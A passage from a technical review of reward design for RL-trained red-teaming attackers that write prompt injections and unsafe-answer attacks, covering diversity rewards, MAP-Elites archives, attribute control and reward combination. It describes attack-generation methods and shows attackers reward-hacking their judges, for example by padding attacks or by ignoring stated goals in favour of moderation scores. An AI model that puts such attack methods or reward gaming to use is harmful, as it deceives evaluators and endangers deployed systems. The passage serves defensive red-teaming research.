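*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested several diversity rewards on RL-Hammer, an attacker that writes prompt injections. The attacker was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. Without a diversity reward, it learned one pattern and used it for nearly every goal. The table shows how similar its attacks were after training with different rewards. Lower numbers mean more variety. The language-model judge is GPT-4o-mini.

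| Diversity reward | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding distance | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge's rating | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Word overlap and embedding distance | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each reward increased measured diversity with almost no loss of attack success. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy with superficial changes. The attacker trained on word overlap changed capitalization and wording, while the one trained on embedding distance put an irrelevant random question before the same core instruction.

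The judge's scores are especially worrying because GPT-4o-mini played no part in training the embedding-distance attacker, yet it rated those attacks as almost completely different from one another. A developer who used it as an independent check would have approved the padded attacks.

A simple model explains why padding works so well. Suppose the embedding of each attack is the sum of the same core vector of length 1 and a padding vector of length a, which is unrelated to the core and to the padding in other attacks. Any two attacks then have a similarity of 1/(1 + a²), which is 1 without padding, 0.5 when a = 1, and 0.2 when a = 2. Real embedding models do not add up parts of a text so neatly, but the attacker can still make the same cookbook question look new by opening one attack with a remark about Peruvian railways and the next with a remark about otters. Limiting the length of attacks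 restricts this. A developer can also delete the opening remark and check whether the attack still works.

A generator can game the word-overlap measure without padding by expressing the same tactic in entirely new words. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding low word overlap raised embedding similarity from 0.65 to 0.72.

Diversity rewards can also push attackers towards odd text. As the history fills with ordinary questions, both the word-overlap and the nearest-neighbour rewards shrink for text an ordinary user would type, so the attacker has to try stranger text. Many of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues print, from both their own attacker and the curiosity-driven one, contain invented compounds and absurd scenes involving animals. Some of these attacks drew harmless, playful answers that the classifier scored as toxic. Novelty rewards make such errors more likely to matter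 because they steer the attacker towards unusual texts, where a classifier is less reliable.

An attacker may also collect the novelty reward with attacks that fail. If success and novelty have equal weights, a cookbook question that succeeds 60% of the time and has a novelty of 0.2 scores 0.8, while a question about washing wool that never succeeds but has a novelty of 0.9 scores 0.9. Halving the weight on novelty puts the cookbook question ahead, but against a well-defended target, where even good attacks succeed only 2% of the time, the wool question would still score higher. Zhao and colleagues found that the curiosity-driven attacker stayed varied against stronger Llama models while its success rate fell sharply. The same problem may have occurred in the run where Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity reward and the attacker almost stopped succeeding.

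Wen and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds settled on different strategies, even without a diversity reward. Training several attackers takes more compute than training one, but the developer does not have to define novelty. Two runs could still settle on the same tactic.

### Archives with hand-made categories

Quality-diversity search, a family of methods from evolutionary computing, keeps many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out step by step. The developer chooses some features and divides their values into a grid of cells, called the archive. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, alters it, measures the new solution's quality and finds which cell it belongs in. The new solution enters the archive if that cell is empty or if it is better than the solution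 already there. Because a strong solution cannot replace a weaker one in another cell, the archive cannot collapse to a single text.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied this to attacks on language models. One language model alters a stored attack, the target answers it, and another language model judges the answer. The archive sorts safety attacks by features such as style and type of risk. Diversity depends on both these categories and the similarity between texts, which the method measures with BLEU. The method keeps a varied set of attacks in the archive and does not train the attacker's parameters.

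The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) applies the method to a harmless task, searching for trivia questions that the target gets wrong. Topic, question word and length define the cells. The search filled 97% of them and did better on quality, coverage and diversity than a baseline that wrote each question from scratch. The baseline left gaps, especially among short questions. A developer can see these gaps in a grid but not in an average embedding distance.

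Padding also has less effect on an archive, at least when the labeller recognises the tactic. The American cookbook question then stays in its cell however much text about otters comes before it. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by strategy and encoding, so that defenders can group attacks and decide which to deal with first. It describes the drawback as a smaller search space.

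That drawback can be considerable. If the recipe company defines a cell as "mentions something American", the cookbook and the Texan oven fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only one of them. Finer categories help, but 10 tactics, 10 topics and 5 lengths already make 500 cells to fill. Zhao and colleagues also object that experts have to design the features, and that Rainbow Teaming needed human-written attacks to start from.

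*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are, instead of using a fixed grid. This removes the need for expert categories, but because the groups depend on the text, it may bring back the problem of one tactic in many wordings. Hand-made categories are safer when the developer already knows which distinctions matter, while learned distances are more useful for finding kinds of attack that nobody has listed.

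In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a search with a MAP-Elites grid to test finished defences, but they consider it impractical for producing thousands of training attacks because it can need hundreds of trials for each task. A trained attacker spreads the computation needed for exploration over all the tasks.

### Learning the tactics from the attacks

He et al. wanted to reward a trained attacker for new tactics without listing the tactics in advance. They examined RL-Hammer and PISmith, a similar attacker with an entropy bonus, and concluded that both kept reusing a few strategies. Their own attacker also writes prompt injections, and its diversity reward takes several steps to calculate.

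A language model first reads each successful attack and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the target, leaving out names, account numbers and other details of the task. An embedding model converts the explanations into vectors. The system then learns a dictionary of tactics by solving

minimise ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁ over D and Γ

The columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the tactics, and Γ contains the weight of each tactic in each explanation. The first term measures how badly the tactics reproduce the explanations. The second penalises large weights, so that each explanation uses only a few tactics.

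For a new attack, the system finds the tactics that best reproduce its explanation, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the attack. The researchers rescale this rating to run from 0 to 1 and call it the explainability score, ES. The coverage reward is

r = success × (1 − ES)

where success is 1 or 0. In the bread example, if the dictionary already contains "implies that the recipe uses American units", a reworded or padded cookbook question gets an ES near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The first successful question about a Texan oven might get a rating of 2, which becomes an ES of 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. A strange question that fails earns no coverage reward at all, which stops the attacker from buying novelty with failures.

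The system rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals. It keeps the old explanations so that the attacker cannot earn the reward again by returning to an earlier tactic, and it adds only new explanations with a low ES so that duplicates do not dominate. The attacker earns no reward for combining known tactics in a new way or for using a known tactic on a new topic. The reward also depends on two language models, and an attacker might learn to phrase an old tactic so that these models describe it as new.

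To measure coverage, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successes at intervals of 25 training steps. They then calculated how well each dictionary explained attacks from ChatInject, a separate collection that none of the attackers had trained on. The approximate scores late in training were:

| | Target: Qwen3-4B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 0.20 | 0.35 |
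| PIPETTE | 0.60 | 0.77 |

RL-Hammer plateaued early, while PISmith stagnated or declined after the first two intervals. The gap is large, but PIPETTE's attacker had trained on the same kind of score, and ChatInject represents only one family of attacks. PISmith's decline also raises doubt about the measure, because adding attacks to a collection cannot reduce the number of tactics it covers. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the dictionary. If so, the score depends on how often tactics recur as well as how many the attacker has found.

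Safety tuning provides a check that does not use ES. He et al. trained copies of each target on each attacker's attacks, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the target learns to imitate correct behaviour. They then tested the tuned copies with three unseen attack methods on 40 test cases. The table gives the ASR of whichever method succeeded most often.

| Target and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
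|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks against Qwen3-4B, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer, yet its attacks gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four rows. In two of those rows the difference is only one or two test cases, since each case counts for 2.5 percentage points. PIPETTE leads the better of the other two methods by three to six cases, and its consistency across all four rows is more persuasive than any single figure. The comparison cannot show how much of this benefit came from the coverage reward, because PIPETTE also supplied the most attacks for both targets (8,299 for Qwen3-4B, compared with PISmith's 7,132) and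 the attackers sampled their texts differently. Size alone is a poor explanation, though, because PISmith's collections were larger than RL-Hammer's and usually protected the target less well.

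## Holding topic, style, meaning and length in place

A diversity reward rewards the attacker for writing texts that differ from its earlier ones, and an easy way to do that is to change the subject. The company wants to test the recipe assistant on bread, but a question about roast chicken gets a higher novelty reward than most new bread questions would, because it is less similar to the existing bread questions. Attribute control is meant to prevent such changes of subject.

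### Kinds of attribute and ways to enforce them

A categorical attribute is either present or absent in a single text. A graded attribute, such as tone or length, comes in degrees. A relational attribute depends on a second text, such as whether the attack means the same as a given question. A distributional attribute belongs to the whole collection. For example, if the company wants half its questions to come from beginners, that can't be checked by looking at a single question.

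A developer can state the attribute in the attacker's instructions, score it in the reward, or let the attacker write freely and filter the results.

| Attribute | Example | In the instructions | In the reward | By filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | about bread | easy to state, but training can erode it | needs a classifier, whose errors the attacker may learn | as accurate as the classifier, but wasteful if few texts pass |
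| Graded | casual, under 30 words | imprecise | gives credit for partial progress, but can encourage exaggeration | needs a cut-off |
| Relational | same meaning as a given question | the prompt must contain the source text | similarity scores can miss a decisive change | a person or model can compare the two texts |
| Distributional | half from beginners | half the prompts can ask for a beginner's question | the right reward depends on the rest of the output | discard the surplus |

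Instructions take almost no effort to add, but if the reward does not depend on them, training does nothing to keep the attacker following them. Perez and colleagues' attacker, for example, drifted towards questions that were themselves offensive.

Filtering does not have this problem, because the attacker never trains against the filter. If b(x) is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for the rest, the texts that pass have the distribution π(x) b(x) / Z, where Z is the share that passes, so they keep their original proportions. The drawback is that filtering can discard most of the attacker's successes. Suppose an attacker trained only on success succeeds 80% of the time, but 2% of its successes are about bread. A thousand attempts then give 16 usable questions. An attacker trained on both success and topic might succeed 30% of the time, but if 90% of its successes are about bread, the same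 thousand attempts give 270.

### Keeping the meaning while fooling a classifier

Much of the early work on attributes concerned attacks on text classifiers. The attacker rewrites a text so that the classifier changes its label, while the correct label is supposed to stay the same. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a small neural network to rewrite film reviews and news stories in this way. They first trained it to produce paraphrases and misspellings, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

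r = 1.0 × R_A + 0.5 × R_S + 0.25 × R_L

R_A is one minus the classifier's probability for the correct label. R_S is the similarity in meaning between the new text and the original, and R_L is their similarity in spelling and wording. A separate network estimates each similarity. The advantage is the reward for a sampled text minus the reward for the text the generator writes when it always picks the most likely token.

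The attack cut the accuracy of a film-review classifier from 89.95% to 18.5%, a relative fall of 79%. Without reinforcement learning, the relative fall was 38%. The researchers then showed people 100 successful attacks, and 94.6% of the labels people gave matched the original text's label. People rated the attacks' similarity to the originals at only 1.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers take this as evidence that the attacks preserve meaning, but the evidence that the attacks preserved the correct label is much stronger than the evidence that they preserved the full meaning.

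Vijayaraghavan and Roy also set one weight close to 1 and the other two close to zero, to see what each part of the reward contributed. They judged the results by reading examples and give no measurements, so the study shows the direction of each weight's effect but not how much meaning the text keeps at a given weight. With almost all the weight on fooling the classifier, the text slowly moved away from the original, but not completely. They attribute the remaining similarity to the earlier training on paraphrases.

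The reward itself gives limited protection. Suppose the original text is "I would bake this loaf again", the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being positive, and both similarity scores run from 0 to 1. The table compares possible rewrites, with made-up scores.

| Rewrite | R_A | R_S | R_L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, unchanged | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| A paraphrase that partly fools the classifier | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.28 |
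| "I would never bake this loaf again" | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.63 |
| An unrelated negative review | 0.95 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

The highest reward goes to a rewrite that doesn't fool the classifier. The rewrite's correct label is now negative, and the classifier predicts negative, but the reward counts this as a successful attack because it still compares the prediction with the old label. The rewrite passes the similarity check because the scores measure how much of the text is the same, while the label can depend on a single word.

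Training makes such mistakes more common, because a good classifier usually changes its prediction when the correct label changes, and the attacker is rewarded for that change. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and 5% of the attacker's rewrites reverse the correct label. Of 1,000 rewrites, 45 will count as successes because the classifier correctly predicted the new label, and 95 because it made an error. About a third of the recorded successes are then false. The reward will reinforce label-reversing rewrites most reliably, since they succeed 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the others.

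Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid the problem in *CAT-Gen* by changing only an attribute that should not affect the label. Their system rewrote product reviews to be about a different kind of product, such as a phone accessory instead of a kitchen tool, and the target classified each review as positive or negative. The system did not use reinforcement learning. They trained an encoder and decoder to copy reviews, then used a product classifier to teach the decoder to change the product. For each review, they tried every available product and kept the one that most increased the sentiment classifier's error. The sentiment classifier's accuracy fell as the number of products to choose from grew.

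The researchers assumed that the correct sentiment stayed the same and reported no human check. One of their examples casts doubt on that assumption, because a positive review of a knife became a review of a phone case that contained the words "only problem".

The doubt affects one of Wang and colleagues' main results. When they retrained the sentiment classifier from scratch, it was scored as right on 49.3% of the attacks that had fooled the first version, compared with more than 80% of those from two older methods that replace individual words. They take this as a sign of stronger attacks. But a review whose sentiment has really changed will also "fool" retrained classifiers, because a correct answer counts as an error. Adding the attacks to the training data raised accuracy on new attacks to 92.5%, which shows that a classifier can learn the assumed labels, whether or not they are right.

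The same problem arises when the target is a language model. Changing "How hot should the oven be for a white loaf?" to "How hot should an American oven be for a white loaf?" barely changes the embedding, but the user now arguably needs a temperature in Fahrenheit. The attack still makes the assistant break the company's rule, but it no longer shows that the assistant breaks the rule on the original question.

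An exact rule is safer for any part of the meaning that the developer can identify in advance. *ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) blocked all changes to web addresses, email addresses and similar items in spam messages, because a message with a different link does something different. Other edits had to meet limits on semantic similarity, spelling and grammar to earn a reward. The finished attacks had an average similarity of 83%, but this is an automated score, and a text can score well on this kind of measure even when the edits have reversed its correct label.

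### Several styles at once

A text may need more than one graded attribute, such as a tone that is both negative and informal. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to continue short prompts in a combination of styles, with one classifier for each style. If a model easily writes informal text but rarely writes text that is both informal and negative, it may become more informal during training and stop exploring negative text. They were not generating attacks, but the same problem would arise with an attack generator's reward.

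They compared five forms of the reward. Three add up the classifiers' raw scores, their probabilities, or scores rescaled to correct overconfidence. The fourth gives +1 for each style with a probability of at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. The fifth, dynamic weighting, changes the weights for each text according to the gradient of each classifier's error, which tends to be larger when the text lacks the style. The table shows the share of texts with each style and the share that would have both if the styles occurred independently.

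| Reward | Negative | Informal | Both | Both, if independent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 45.55% | 59.30% | 38.50% | 27.0% | 76.63 |
| Rescaled scores | 45.85% | 66.05% | 19.04% | 30.3% | 73.48 |
| Raw scores | 56.30% | 74.45% | 52.65% | 41.9% | 98.86 |
| +1 or −1 | 62.00% | 76.00% | 56.80% | 47.1% | 32.34 |
| Dynamic weighting | 65.90% | 76.70% | 60.25% | 50.5% | 31.46 |

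The rescaled scores appear to have produced many texts with one style and few with both, but the 19.04% figure may be a misprint, since it is the only share in the table that a test of 2,000 prompts could not produce. Even if it is, averaging attribute scores over a collection can hide how few texts have every attribute. If 60% of an attacker's texts are informal and 60% are about bread, as few as 20% may be both.

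Dynamic weighting did best, but the simple +1 or −1 reward came close. A reward with a threshold gives the model no reason to exaggerate a style the text already has, which may be why both did well on perplexity. The reason dynamic weighting did slightly better is less clear, because the paper gives two conflicting formulas for it. Under one, a text that barely has a style can get a higher reward than a text that has it strongly.

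The classifiers that supplied the reward also produced these percentages, so a superficial version of a style would raise both the reward and the percentages. The classifiers also varied in quality. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.90 for formality but only 0.53 for emotion. An attacker rewarded by the emotion classifier for sounding sad would learn largely from the classifier's mistakes. De Langis and colleagues discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence from the original model above 20, because they had found repetitive reward hacking at larger values.

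### A share of the whole collection

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, distinguish *pointwise* constraints, which every text must meet, from *distributional* ones, which set a share for the whole output. They look for the distribution p that meets all the constraints while staying as close as possible to the original model a, as measured by KL divergence. For distributional constraints, the solution has the form

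p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp( λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … )

Each φ is a feature of the text, for example 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if not. Each λ is a number chosen to give the required share. To find the λs, the researchers take a large sample from the original model, weight each text by the exponential, and adjust the λs until the weighted shares match the required ones. They then train a new model to imitate p.

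In the main example, only 7.4% of a model's biographies were about women, and the aim was 50%. The odds had to rise from 0.08 to 1, a factor of 12.5, so λ was log 12.5, about 2.53. The constraint changes only the balance between biographies of women and biographies of men, and leaves the relative proportions within each group the same.

Khalifa and colleagues argue that a reward for individual texts cannot enforce such a share. That is true without a KL penalty, because the model with the highest reward would write only about women. With a penalty, the formula has the same form as the optimum derived earlier for an attacker, and a reward of β × λ for each biography of a woman would give exactly 50%. At β = 0.1 this reward is 0.253, while a reward of 0.2 would give 37% and 0.3 would give 62%. For an attacker, the right value also depends on how often texts with the feature succeed, which changes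 during training. The method's practical advantage is therefore that it calculates the reward, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

The results fell short of most of the shares that the researchers wanted to increase.

| Constraint | Before | Wanted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (only constraint) | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
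| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The last four rows come from one experiment with four constraints. Khalifa and colleagues describe its results as close to the desired shares, which is true of business and sports, but science reached only half its target. The model had the most trouble with features that it rarely wrote at first. In another experiment, all biographies had to be about scientists and half had to be about women, but only 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% about women. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the second stage, where a network has to imitate the ideal distribution, rather than to the constraints themselves.

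Filtering can remove the imbalance that remains after training. From 1,000 of the original biographies, a developer could keep all 74 women and an equal number of men, for a balanced set of only 148. After training, the same method gives 734. A developer could also build a collection of attacks by training the generator and then filtering its output.

The paper also shows how a model can meet a pointwise constraint superficially. In one test, a classifier had to rate each text "very positive". A model trained with PPO and a KL penalty wrote the same two lines of newspaper publicity in almost 8,000 of 10,000 samples. The classifier accepted both lines, although one only urged readers to be the first to know.

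### A separate question for every goal

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats each attack's goal as an attribute to hold in place. A language model generates thousands of goals by inventing them from a few examples or by rewriting requests from a collection of human red teaming. Each goal has an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge. For example, if the instruction is to persuade the user to exercise daily, the criterion is that the answer urges daily exercise. The attacker's prompt contains the instruction and a plain example attack that rarely works. The success score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer meets the criterion.

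The full reward multiplies four terms:

R = R_success × R_similarity × R_diversity × R_length

The similarity term keeps the attack close to the example in the prompt. Each goal has a different example, so the term also discourages the attacker from writing the same text for every goal. A steep S-shaped curve converts cosine similarity into the reward, so that similarities of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 earn about 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. An exact copy earns the most, about 0.92, and only the success term discourages copying.

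The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, and the diversity term rewards each new attempt for differing in style from the most similar earlier one. Ordinary embedding distance would mix style with subject matter, so the researchers remove the part of each embedding that describes the goal. They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch, find the directions that these span, and subtract each attack's projection onto them:

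φ_style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)P

The matrix P projects onto the goal directions. Suppose embeddings have only three dimensions, the first of which represents the goal, and two attacks have the embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9 because they share a goal. Removing the first dimension leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose similarity is 0, so the second attack gets full credit for its new style. In practice the separation is imperfect because the goal directions come from complete example attacks, so removing them also removes any differences in style among the examples.

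The length term discourages padding, which the researchers found to be an easy way to increase diversity. It falls from 1 to 0.5 as the attack grows from a set minimum length to twice that length. They stopped the term at 0.5 because length mattered less than the other requirements and because a term near zero hurts training.

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt at a goal, and the diversity term applies only to later attempts. When a term does not apply, it is a constant.

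The target was GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. The researchers trained three attackers with each method and had each attacker make ten attempts at goals outside the training set. The first task was prompt injection, with 4,664 training goals and 1,102 test goals. The injected text was hidden in web pages during training and in the results of function calls during testing. The tables show the average over all ten attempts and the variation among the three attackers.

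| Prompt injection | Diversity | Style diversity | Success on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| One attempt per goal in training | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Several attempts | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Several attempts, style diversity | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

Reinforcement learning made the attackers far more successful with little loss of overall diversity. The style reward had a modest effect, given the variation between runs. The yes/no question was the only measure of success, so success here means achieving the stated goal.

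The second task was to make the target give unsafe answers, with 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals. The success score was now the average of the answer to the goal's yes/no question and the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The published success rate counts any answer the moderation classifier flags, while the last column shows how often the answer met the stated goal.

| Unsafe answers | Diversity | Style diversity | Flagged by moderation | Met the goal |
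|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | not stated |
| Moderation reward only | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.01 |
| One attempt per goal in training | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Several attempts | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Several attempts, style diversity | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.03 |

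The attackers trained on several attempts met the stated goal only 3% of the time, although they look best on the usual two measures, with high success and more variety. A developer who asked for attacks on 654 different goals would have received mostly attacks that caused some unsafe answer, but hardly any that caused the one requested. The researchers acknowledge that the attackers mostly optimised the moderation score and largely ignored the question about the goal.

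This was possible because the success term averages two scores. An attack that ignores the goal but gets 0.95 from the moderation classifier has a success score of 0.475. An attack that pursues the goal, and gets 0.95 on both scores when it works and zero when it fails, has to work half the time to average as much. Few attacks on a well-defended target succeed that often. The researchers mention in a footnote that they could have multiplied the two scores, in which case an attack that ignored the goal would have scored almost nothing.

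The drop from 15% to 3% may have a separate cause. The similarity term applies only to the first attempt. After that, only the yes/no question ties the attack to the goal, and the attackers had learned to neglect that question. The paper does not test this explanation.

Another experiment, with one run per version, removed parts of the safety task's reward. The yes/no question alone gave little more diversity than the moderation reward, while rewarding similarity to the example increased diversity considerably. However, an attack can resemble the example without achieving its goal, because it can repeat the subject and vocabulary while asking for something else that the moderation classifier will flag.

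### When the attribute competes with success

*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a context instead of a goal. The attacker, a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, receives an ordinary snippet of text, usually from Reddit, and writes an attack related to it. A consistency reward measures the cosine similarity between the snippet and the target's answer. The researchers hoped that varied snippets would produce varied topics.

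They also reward topic diversity directly, using embeddings from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier trained to distinguish kinds of harm. In a test on existing attacks, these embeddings gave low diversity scores (0.03 to 0.05) to collections with many templates but only one harmful topic, and higher scores (0.11 to 0.15) to collections with one template and many topics. Ordinary sentence embeddings often reversed this ranking. The result depends on the classifier, since another classifier, DuoGuard, gave a collection about economic harm a higher score than any of the collections with one template and many topics.

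The main reward combines success, topic diversity and consistency through harmonic means. The harmonic mean of two scores, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either score is low. For example, a success score of 0.9 and a topic score of 0.1 give 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. The reward shrinks further if diversity of wording falls below a threshold. Fluency, the KL penalty and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar tokens are separate terms.

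The table shows the results against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when the researchers removed the consistency reward or replaced the snippets with broad categories of harm.

| Version | ASR | Average topic diversity | Topic diversity per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets and consistency reward | 23.6% | 0.136 | 3.23 |
| Snippets, no consistency reward | 61.76% | 0.028 | 1.72 |
| Broad categories and consistency reward | 6.68% | 0.283 | 1.89 |

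Without the consistency reward, the attacker succeeded more than twice as often but returned to a narrow range of topics. With only a broad category to work from, it covered more topics but rarely succeeded. ASR also varied with the source of the snippets, from 7.85% for Reddit questions to 20.70% for news and 23.6% for the default Reddit posts. A developer who tried only one source could easily have mistaken its effect for a property of the target.

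Ding and colleagues prefer the first version because of the last column, which adds up the topic diversity of the successful attacks. They say their method finds 50% more distinct weaknesses than earlier methods, but the column is the ASR multiplied by the average diversity, not a count of weaknesses. The classifier that measured diversity also supplied the reward. The evidence for a trade-off between ASR and topic diversity is stronger, because the trade-off also appeared when they added the topic reward to other attackers. The ASR of Zhao and colleagues' attacker fell from 79.9% to 48.1%, while its topic diversity rose from 0.017 to 0.048.

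Sometimes an attack can succeed only if it lacks a required attribute, so enforcing the attribute prevents success. Suppose the recipe assistant gives Fahrenheit temperatures only when a question mentions something American, and the company requires questions that mention nothing American. The attacks then stop working, every question in a GRPO group earns the same success score, and the attacker can improve only on the other parts of the reward. The low ASR would be correct for the questions the company asked for, but the company would miss a fault it would probably want to fix.

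Before it trains with the attribute, the company can check whether the requirement is compatible with success by running an attacker without the restriction and filtering its successes. If 30 of 200 successful questions contain no American reference, the two are compatible, and the reward has something to reinforce. If all 200 contain one, questions without American references probably make up less than about 1.5% of the attacker's successes. Either the fault is confined to American contexts or this attacker seldom tries anything else. A second attacker, started from questions without American references, would help show which.

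## Sums, products and normalisation as ways of combining rewards

An average lets a high score on one objective offset a low score on another, which is how OpenAI's attackers could neglect their stated goals. Averaging is one form of *scalarisation*, which means turning several objectives into one number. Other forms allow less offsetting but have their own drawbacks.

Suppose every text has a success score s and a fluency score f, both between 0 and 1. A weighted sum is w × s + (1 − w) × f, where w is the weight on success. A product is s × f. A gate counts one score only if another passes a threshold. Pareto-based selection compares texts in pairs instead of combining their scores into one number. One text *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The method discards the dominated texts, and the rest form the Pareto front.

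The recipe attacker has three candidate questions. X is a garbled string that usually gets a Fahrenheit answer, Z is a well-written question that rarely does, and W is a slightly clumsy question that gets one almost half the time. The table lists each question's (success, fluency) scores and its reward.

| Rule | X (0.9, 0.1) | Z (0.1, 0.9) | W (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
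| Sum, weight of 0.7 on success | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.2025 |
| Success, counted only if fluency is at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Success, plus fluency if success is at least 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Pareto-based selection | keep | keep | keep |

### Why no weights favour the balanced question

No weighted sum can make W the best choice. With a weight of w on success, X gets a reward of 0.1 + 0.8w and Z gets 0.9 − 0.8w. These rewards average 0.5, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, while W gets 0.45 at every weight.

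This can be seen on a graph with success and fluency as its axes. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving the line outwards until it touches the last point. W lies just inside the straight line between X and Z, so the last point touched is always X or Z. W is still on the Pareto front, because neither X nor Z dominates it. If W scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would lie outside the line between X and Z and have the highest weighted sum for any w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

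A main objection to fixed weights in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is that they cannot reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards. How serious this is depends on what the developer wants to balance. An attacker that writes X and Z equally often averages 0.5 on success and fluency, which beats W on both. If the developer asked for averages of at least 0.45, this mixture would meet both targets, although no single question in it does. The developer would end up with garbled strings that work and good questions that mostly fail.

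Weights also give poor control over such a mixture. At equal weights, every mixture of X and Z earns the same reward. Without a KL penalty, the best attacker writes only X at w = 0.51 and only Z at w = 0.49.

### Products and floors

A product requires each text to do well on both scores, so the half-and-half mixture of X and Z averages 0.09, less than half of W's reward. A product responds to proportional rather than absolute changes, so doubling a text's fluency raises the reward as much as doubling its success. Developers can set priorities with exponents, as in sᵃ × fᵇ. W scores higher than X until a is about 2.2 times b.

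In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) compared multiplying rewards with averaging them. Their set-up resembled an attack generator, although the tasks were harmless. They trained a small model to write five-token prompts for a frozen language model and scored the responses with automated measures. In one task, the frozen model had to rewrite modern English in Shakespeare's style while keeping the content and sounding positive.

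They also tried two less familiar methods. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region of score space that a set of outputs dominates, measured from zero. The *multiple gradient descent algorithm* searches for a change to the model's parameters that improves every objective at once. The table shows the average scores on the Shakespeare task.

| Training method | Content | Style | Sentiment | Average |
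|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 19.56 | 79.25 | 38.28 | 45.69 |
| Product | 34.58 | 57.78 | 35.11 | 42.49 |
| Hypervolume | 25.39 | 67.91 | 38.76 | 44.02 |
| Multiple gradient descent | 22.37 | 66.51 | 38.11 | 42.33 |

Jafari and colleagues describe the product and hypervolume methods as improving all the objectives together, but compared with the average reward, the product raised content, the weakest score, by 15 points while lowering style by 21 and sentiment by 3. On a second task, translation from German, the average and the product differed by less than one point on every score. The choice of formula seems to matter mainly when objectives compete. The models were small and old by 2024 standards, and the researchers evaluated each method at the checkpoint with the highest average product, which favours the product reward.

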